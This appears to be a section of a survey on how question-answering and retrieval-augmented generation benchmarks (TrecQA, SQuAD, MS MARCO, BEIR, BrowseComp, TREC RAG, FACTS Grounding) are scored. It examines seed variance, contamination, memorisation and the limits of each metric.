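A gain of 0.002 means little if training the same network again can change its score by more than that. Crane tested this with the small convolutional network that Sequiera and colleagues had released. Each experiment changed one condition that papers often don't report. One is the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting weights and other random choices in training. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest MAP.

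| What changed | TrecQA (raw) | WikiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed (200 values) | 0.039 | 0.071 |
| Version of PyTorch, the software library | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| Processor or graphics card | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Number of processor threads (1 to 6) | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Version of the network's own code | 0.087 | 0.148 |

The last row differs slightly from the others because some changes to the code fixed bugs or added features, so the network itself was no longer quite the same. But if a paper names the network without the version of its code, readers cannot tell which of these scores to expect.

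The nine results from 2014 to 2017 in Crane's table for the raw version changed the record by between −0.004 and +0.033. Each change was smaller than the spread from random seeds alone. None of the eleven changes listed for WikiQA exceeds 0.037, which is about half the spread from seeds on that dataset.

Comparing a gain with the full spread is somewhat too strict a test of the published systems, because the spread is the distance between the highest and lowest scores in 200 runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, that distance is about 5.5 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.007 on TrecQA. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.010. A gain of 0.002 or 0.004 is well within that, while chance in training is unlikely to produce a gain of 0.033. The choice of the 100 test questions adds further random variation.

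Chance also affects what gets published. Crane notes that with an unlucky seed, the network would have scored slightly below earlier work and might never have been published, while with a lucky one it would have scored above later papers. Crane recommends reporting results from many seeds instead of a single score.

None of this casts doubt on the long-term rise. The best published score on WikiQA rose from 0.619 to 0.743 in those eleven steps, far more than differences between random seeds can explain. The published scores are good evidence that systems from 2020 rank TrecQA's candidates better than systems from 2010, but poor evidence about which of two systems from 2016 was better.

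### SQuAD and the human score

When Rajpurkar and colleagues released SQuAD in June 2016, their model had an F1 of 51.0, against 86.8 for people. In January 2018, a model from Alibaba passed people on exact match, by 82.44 to 82.304, though people still had the higher F1. The test set has roughly 10,000 questions, so the model's lead on exact match was about 14 questions.

The human score changed over time. Rajpurkar and colleagues first reported 77.0 for exact match, a figure the models would have passed sooner than the later one. The score measures how often one paid worker marked the same words as others, not how well a careful reader can do. A model can also learn from tens of thousands of examples where workers usually begin and end an answer, while a person taking the test has no such practice.

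Press reports often claimed much more than the result supported. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) says below the headline only that the model scored better than humans on a Stanford test, though it also says the model answered more than 100,000 questions, which is the size of the whole dataset. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, on Alibaba's own news site Alizila, pointed to uses such as answering customers' questions during a shopping festival. In *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact rejected that claim and quoted SQuAD's creator as saying that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder".

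The Next Web quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who objected that SQuAD shows machines can highlight relevant passages, not that they understand them. SQuAD gives the system the right paragraph, but the same article said the AI could search all of Wikipedia for the answer. DrQA, which did have to search Wikipedia, had scored far lower the year before.

SQuAD 2.0 added unanswerable questions in 2018, which put models below human performance again, but they passed it the following year. On Stanford's leaderboard, humans score 86.8 on exact match and 89.5 on F1. The top entry, from June 2021, scores 90.9 and 93.2 and was still first in May 2024. By then the best systems had been above the human score for years, so the leaderboard was of little use for measuring progress in reading.

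### Near-ties at the top of MS MARCO

MS MARCO's leaderboards have thousands of test questions, so luck in the choice of questions should matter less. Lin, Campos and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Significant Improvements over the State of the Art?* for the document ranking leaderboard, where systems search 3.2 million web pages. Ten runs took first place in turn between August 2020 and February 2021. They compared the first run with each of the other nine on the 5,793 test questions, using three statistical tests.

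The improvement over the first run was significant in all three tests only from the fifth record-holder onwards, when the lead had grown to 0.024 in MRR. The second, third and fourth record-holders had leads of 0.003, 0.015 and 0.018. The tenth led the ninth by 0.011, with p-values of 0.01, 0.11 and 0.15, so the difference was not significant in two of the tests even before any correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the other gains between successive record-holders were smaller. Some may still be real, because runs by the same team can be so similar that a small difference is consistent.

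The leaderboard's single score also doesn't show what kind of improvement a run made. Each test question has one marked document, so for any two runs, both, only one or neither will have it in their top 100. The table compares three pairs of record-holders. Its average ranks cover only the questions for which both runs found the document.

| Runs | Gain in MRR | Only the older run found it | Only the newer run found it | Average rank, older run | Average rank, newer run |
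|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 0.003 | 9% | 16% | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| 1st and 8th | 0.036 | 15% | 15% | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| 9th and 10th | 0.011 | 12% | 17% | 5.2 | 5.8 |

The second run found the marked document for 7% more of the questions than the first, but usually ranked it lower, and the two effects nearly cancel out in MRR. The eighth run found no more marked documents than the first but ranked them higher.

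For question answering, this difference matters more than the gain in MRR. A system whose reader processes all 100 documents benefits from recall, so it might do better with the tenth run than the ninth, and much better with the second than the first. A person who looks only at the first few results might prefer the older run in both cases. Lin and colleagues argue that nobody can say which run is better overall without deciding how bad it is for a user to miss the document.

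When Craswell and colleagues redrew the passage leaderboard's questions at random, the best run usually stayed first, so not every lead is effectively a tie. But neither these redraws nor significance tests can detect an advantage that comes from the editors' marks.

### Retrievers away from MS MARCO

A high leaderboard rank does not show that a retriever works on other collections. *BEIR*, by Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021), tested retrievers on 18 collections, including biomedical papers, questions about finance and claims to check against Wikipedia. Most of the learned systems had been trained on MS MARCO and were tested without further training.

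The MS MARCO scores of two systems did not predict which would transfer better to other collections. TAS-B, a learned retriever with one vector per passage, had an NDCG of 0.408 on MS MARCO, and a re-ranker that read the question together with each of BM25's top passages had 0.413. BM25 itself had 0.228. Averaged over the other collections, the re-ranker was about 11% ahead of BM25, while TAS-B was about 3% behind it and other retrievers of its kind were further behind.

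Training data is one likely reason. A retriever with one vector per passage has to learn in advance which features of a text matter, and from MS MARCO it learns those that matter for short web questions. The experiments with rare names also suggest this, since DPR trailed BM25 on simple questions of an unfamiliar kind. But part of BM25's advantage may come from the labels, because assessors for some of the collections judged mainly what keyword searches had found.

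Learned retrievers have since improved on this test. E5, released in 2022 and trained on a very large collection of paired web texts but no labelled questions, beat BM25's average on BEIR, and many later models score higher. The later models' averages are harder to interpret as evidence of transfer, because developers now often train on questions from some of BEIR's own collections. On BrowseComp-Plus, which has very different questions, whether a current learned retriever beats BM25 depends on how researchers set up BM25.

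### Several changes at once

Even when a rise in scores is real, the record rarely shows what caused it. On the clean version of TrecQA, the best MAP rose from 0.868 to 0.943 within about a year. TANDA, which reached 0.943, started from RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model, and trained on a large answer selection dataset made from Natural Questions before training on TrecQA. The earlier system used neither RoBERTa nor that dataset. Because the list gives only one score for each system, readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from the model, the extra data or the way TANDA combined them. Separating these effects would require an experiment that changed one of them at a time.

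The effect of tuning is even harder to separate from the effect of the method. Teams that compete for first place tune their own system carefully but often copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper. The wide differences between published versions of BM25, and between the two word-overlap baselines on TrecQA, suggest how much lower a baseline can score when it is poorly tuned. Failed attempts mostly stay unpublished, so readers don't know how many systems a group tried before one set a record.

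The ACL list has 40 entries for TrecQA, and a better search engine could not have raised any of their scores, because the candidates were fixed in 2007. This fits Yang and colleagues' view that researchers had dropped retrieval from the problem, but it does not prove that the benchmarks caused this. Many of these groups studied language rather than search, and without TrecQA they might have built another test with supplied sentences. The benchmarks also did not stop work on retrieval. ORQA and DPR appeared in 2019 and 2020, while teams were still setting records on TrecQA, and MS MARCO's passages became the main training data for the learned retrievers that followed.

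## Tests of current systems that search and write answers

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test of research agents on the live web. BrowseComp-Plus takes its questions from BrowseComp. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes BrowseComp's 1,266 questions as hard to solve but with short answers that are easy to verify.

### BrowseComp

The question writers started from a fact they already had, then chose clues that each fit many candidates but together fit only one. One question asks for a paper from a certain conference between 2018 and 2023 whose first author was an undergraduate at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author was an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania. Checking a proposed title takes a few minutes, but finding the right one may require looking up who wrote thousands of papers. OpenAI's team also confirmed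 that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of its Deep Research agent could not solve the questions.

BrowseComp scores only an agent's final answer, which a language model usually compares with the reference answer. It does not score the pages the agent visits or cites. The people who wrote the questions already knew the answers, so the test is closer to a quiz than to a search by someone who wants to learn something.

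Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard, collects the scores that the labs report, along with the tools each lab used.

| System | Correct (%) | Reported set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several agents | 88.5 | Several agents working together |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9 | Search, browsing and Python |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4 | "xhigh" reasoning setting |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one agent | 84.3 | Search, page fetching, code, and shortening of its own context |

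By October 2026, four entries on Steel.dev's list had scored 90.8% or higher. One of them is probably Claude Opus 5, since *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it scored 90.8% for "agentic search".

Running the full test is expensive, so some researchers use only part of it. *BrowseMaster* (2025) reports results on 200 randomly chosen questions because of the cost of searching, and *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* uses 60 questions for development and 60 for validation. If a system gets half the questions right, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way with 200 questions and 13 with 60.

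### What the final score combines

Using several agents instead of one raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 4.2 points, more than the gap between any two single-agent systems in the table. The search engine can matter even more. GPT-5 gained 14 points on BrowseComp-Plus when Chen and colleagues changed only the retriever. A lead of a point or two on BrowseComp is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

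Nobody can settle the matter by repeating the runs exactly, because the web keeps changing. A fixed corpus solves this, but BrowseComp-Plus uses one that its makers collected for the test questions. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix*, moved the evidence into a general collection of 553 million documents to make the search more realistic.

A correct answer may also come from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports tests of recent models on BrowseComp with and without tools. A question counted as answered if any of a model's four attempts was correct. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions without tools and gained 28.5 points with them, for a total of 73.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached a similar total, 69.8%, but depended much more on search, answering 20.4% without tools and gaining 49.4 points with them. Four attempts make lucky guesses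 more likely, so the scores without tools are higher than single attempts would give. Still, OpenAI had rejected questions that its models could answer in 2025, so later models must have learned many of the answers or become better at guessing them.

*LiveBrowseComp* also reports results on BrowseComp-Plus with every document that supported the answer removed from the search index. Six models averaged 26.1% with no tools and 6.2% when they could search this index. The paper concludes that agents use the web mainly to confirm their own guesses. Some of the drop may reflect reasonable caution, since a careful agent would also abandon a guess it could not confirm. The remaining documents also included distractors, which could have misled the agents.

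The agents' search records are more direct evidence. More than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in search results. When a search returned supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

To reduce the role of memory, *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the preceding 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the ranking of the models changed. People needed about as much effort on both sets, so the new answers do not seem harder to find. The protection against memorized answers is temporary because later models can learn these facts in training.

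### Search-time contamination

An agent searching the live web may also find the benchmark itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels of contamination. A search may return a link to a site that hosts the benchmark, a page with the question, or a page with both the question and its answer. They note that Han and colleagues, who first described the problem in 2025, looked only for links to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. That method misses leaks on forums and exam websites, and it counts links that reveal no answer.

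Wang and colleagues mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent whose every step they could inspect, on six sets of medical questions. A language model judged whether each page gave away the answer. People checked the leaks it reported for one set and confirmed about 95% of them.

On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found a leaked answer for 507 of 2,089 questions. It answered about 95% of these correctly, compared with 84.7% of the rest and 87.3% overall. If the leaked questions were otherwise as hard as the others, the leaks raised the score by about 2.6 points.

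The largest effect that Wang and colleagues report is about 4 points, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. This appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those for which no benchmark site came up (20.8%). But the agent found the answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions for which a benchmark site came up.

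The agent's tentative answers show the effect of a leak more clearly. On MedQA, 8% were correct just before the agent found a page with the answer, and 90% just afterwards. These figures somewhat exaggerate the jump, because the agent was marked wrong when it had no tentative answer yet.

Wang and colleagues also tested three other systems on 100 MedQA questions.

| System | Visited a page with question and answer (%) | Correct without web search (%) | Correct with web search (%) |
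|---|---|---|---|
| Valyu Deep Research | 0 | – | 87 |
| Step Deep Research | 9 | 92 | 93 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 60 | 97 | 99 |

Gemini found the answer to most of the questions but gained only 2 points from searching, because it could already answer nearly all of them. Frequent leaks do not necessarily raise a score much, but they make the score poor evidence of how well a system searches.

Valyu seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, which would explain why it found no leaks. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, its leakage rate was 78%. Whether this is contamination is debatable, since a search system is supposed to find the article behind a question.

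Websites copy medical exam questions widely, so leaks are probably less common for most other tests. Wang and colleagues recommend testing on closed collections, keeping full records of each search, and restricting access to benchmark questions.

### Scoring documents, facts and citations separately

The TREC RAG Track, a yearly evaluation of retrieval-augmented generation that began in 2024, gives all participants the same corpus and scores the parts of a system separately. In 2025, the track received more than 150 submissions on 105 requests. NIST's assessors judged documents and answers for 22 of these requests, and citations for 17.

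Assessors score retrieval using a list of each request's subtopics. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, a passage gets a grade of 2 for covering one subtopic in detail, 3 for covering two or three, and 4 for covering four or more.

The track scores answers using nuggets, which are short statements of facts that an answer should contain. In 2025, language models drafted the nuggets from relevant documents and NIST's assessors edited them. A "vital" nugget is necessary for a good answer, while an "okay" nugget is useful but optional. The table is based on an example from Upadhyay and colleagues of a request about the effect of sports on society.

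| Nugget | Importance | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is very unequal and controversial | Vital | Full |
| Events such as the Olympics foster national pride | Vital | Partial |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | Vital | Partial |
| Sports create social cohesion and community identity | Okay | Full |
| Major leagues earn most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | Okay | None |

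The main score counts only fully supported vital nuggets, so this answer gets 1/3. With half credit for partial support, it would get 2/3. If okay nuggets counted as much as vital ones and partial support earned no credit, it would get 2/5.

Sander and Dietz (2021) proposed a related method, *EXAM*, which scores a system's article by the share of hidden exam questions that a program answers correctly using only that article. They tested it on systems that assembled articles for textbook topics, with the textbook's own questions as the exam. Its ranking of the systems had a Kendall's τ of 0.57 with rankings based on human judgments, so about 78% of pairs were in the same order. ROUGE, which compares an article's wording with the textbook's, had almost no correlation with the human rankings.

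EXAM does not depend on where a system got its information, so it can score even a model that uses no documents. For the same reason, it cannot check sources, and neither can nugget scoring by itself. The track therefore also measures citation support. For each sentence in an answer, an assessor reads the first document cited and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose a three-sentence answer has one sentence with partial support, one with full support and one without a citation. Its citation precision is the average over the two citations, (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and its citation recall is the average over all three sentences, (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.50. A sentence can score too low if only its second citation supports it.

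The two kinds of score often disagree. These are some of the runs from 2025.

| Run | Vital nuggets | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| uema2lab_base | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.84 |

Of the 20 runs that assessors scored entirely by hand, the one with the best citations covered the fewest vital nuggets. Its name suggests that it used no language model. If it copied sentences from the passages, its citations would easily support them. The run uema2lab_base covered more than a quarter of the vital nuggets, but a reader could seldom have confirmed its statements from its citations.

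A system can also raise its citation precision just by deleting weak citations. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, removed the citations that a language model judged unsupported. In their own tests, precision rose from 0.725 to 0.926, while recall stayed at 0.731. In the answers they submitted, 24% of the statements had no citation.

### Whether better retrieval went with better answers

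Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, studied this with data from the 2024 RAG track and from NeuCLIR, a TREC track with news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. They combined 15 search set-ups with several ways of writing an answer, using the same language model throughout. They measured retrieval with a version of NDCG that gives less credit for facts an earlier document already supplied, and scored each answer by the share of nuggets it covered with a proper citation. The table gives the correlation between the two scores across the 15 set-ups, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

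| How the system searches | NeuCLIR | RAG track |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Three queries | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Ten short queries | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Repeated searches to fill gaps | 0.29 | – |

Better retrieval went with better answers in every case, most reliably when the system searched only once. With 15 set-ups, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The correlation of 0.40 also depends heavily on one set-up whose answers scored about half as high as the next worst. Without that set-up, it would be about 0.70.

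A system that searches repeatedly can make up for a weak retriever by trying new queries. On NeuCLIR, such a system gave its best answers when it started with BM25 and reordered the results, although 12 of the other 14 set-ups had better retrieval scores. But repeated searching did not produce better answers overall than the simpler methods.

The choice of retrieval score also affects how closely it tracks answer quality. For individual NeuCLIR requests, ordinary NDCG, which rewards relevant documents even if they repeat each other, had a correlation of −0.02 to 0.14 with answer quality. For the version that discounts repeated facts, the correlation was 0.26 to 0.56. A long report needs many different facts, so documents that repeat the same point add little. On the RAG track's shorter questions, the two scores were closer.

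Upadhyay and colleagues do not report a correlation for 2025, but their results include a small test of the question. A team from Johns Hopkins University appears, judging by the names of its runs, to have used four retrievers with the same answering system, which apparently searches repeatedly.

| Retriever | NDCG at 30 | Vital nuggets in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 0.657 | 0.28 |
| Fsrrf | 0.646 | 0.27 |
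| Qwen | 0.624 | 0.29 |
| Jina | 0.536 | 0.29 |

The differences in retrieval had no visible effect on the answers. When the team paired the first retriever with a different answering system, which seems to have used GPT-5, the answers covered 47% of the vital nuggets. With only 22 requests, small effects of retrieval could have gone unnoticed, but changing the answering system had a large effect.

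The 2026 track moved to the 553-million-document collection and asked for reports of up to 1,024 words. Irankhah and colleagues' retrieval run scored 0.910 for nugget coverage in its documents, but their answers covered only 0.461 of the vital nuggets. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because the first also includes half credit for okay nuggets and the answering system used a slightly different list of documents. Still, most of the loss seems to have come after retrieval. The team attributes this to its system assembling separate claims without planning the whole answer.

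Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, also found that the model writing the answers mattered most. In their development tests, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with other models lowered a three-point quality score by between 0.40 and 1.07. Ten of 12 changes to other parts of the system shifted the score by no more than 0.07. The tests used only 15 requests, and a model judged the answers. All the search methods were fairly good, so the tests do not show that a system could manage with poor retrieval.

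One of their runs shows why it helps to inspect each stage. For a request about rules for AI in hiring, the system made 12 searches and wrote a 922-word draft. A reviewing step then requested a citation in the opening sentence, and the model returned only that sentence, which the program accepted as the whole report. The run scored zero on this request, although neither the search nor the draft caused the failure.

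Human preferences can differ from nugget scores too. In the first of two rounds, assessors compared complete answers from two of the team's systems and preferred the one built on the open model GLM-5 for 13 of 17 requests, although its coverage of vital nuggets was lower (0.853 versus 0.892). Its reports were usually shorter and always easier to read by a standard formula, but Zendel and colleagues could not show that this explained the preference. The second round used different requests, and assessors first listed the required facts. They rated the other system higher, but the difference could have been due to chance.

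### Tests that still supply the document

In 2026, the RAG track dropped its task with supplied passages, so every participant had to search. Other tests still include such a task, because many people give a model a contract, a medical text or a financial report and want an answer based only on that document.

FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, tests this use. Each prompt contains a request and a full document of up to 32,000 tokens, and calls for a long response (*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). The 1,719 examples come from areas such as medicine, law, finance and retail (*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, 2025). The makers published 860 and kept 859 private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the whole test. The prompt writers had to avoid tasks that need creativity, expert knowledge or mathematics (*The FACTS Leaderboard*).

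Several language models judge each response in two steps. They first reject it if it does not fulfil the request, then check whether the document supports everything in it. Without the first step, a model could score well by copying a single sentence from the document. In the original version, the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and combining their verdicts was meant to reduce the bias of any one judge. An early leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%. The second version uses the same prompts but newer judges, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

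This test penalizes a model for making a true statement from memory if the document does not support it, whereas BrowseComp gives full credit for a remembered answer. Because the model is given the document, a failed search cannot explain an unsupported claim. Developers can therefore use the test to compare how faithfully models keep to a text.
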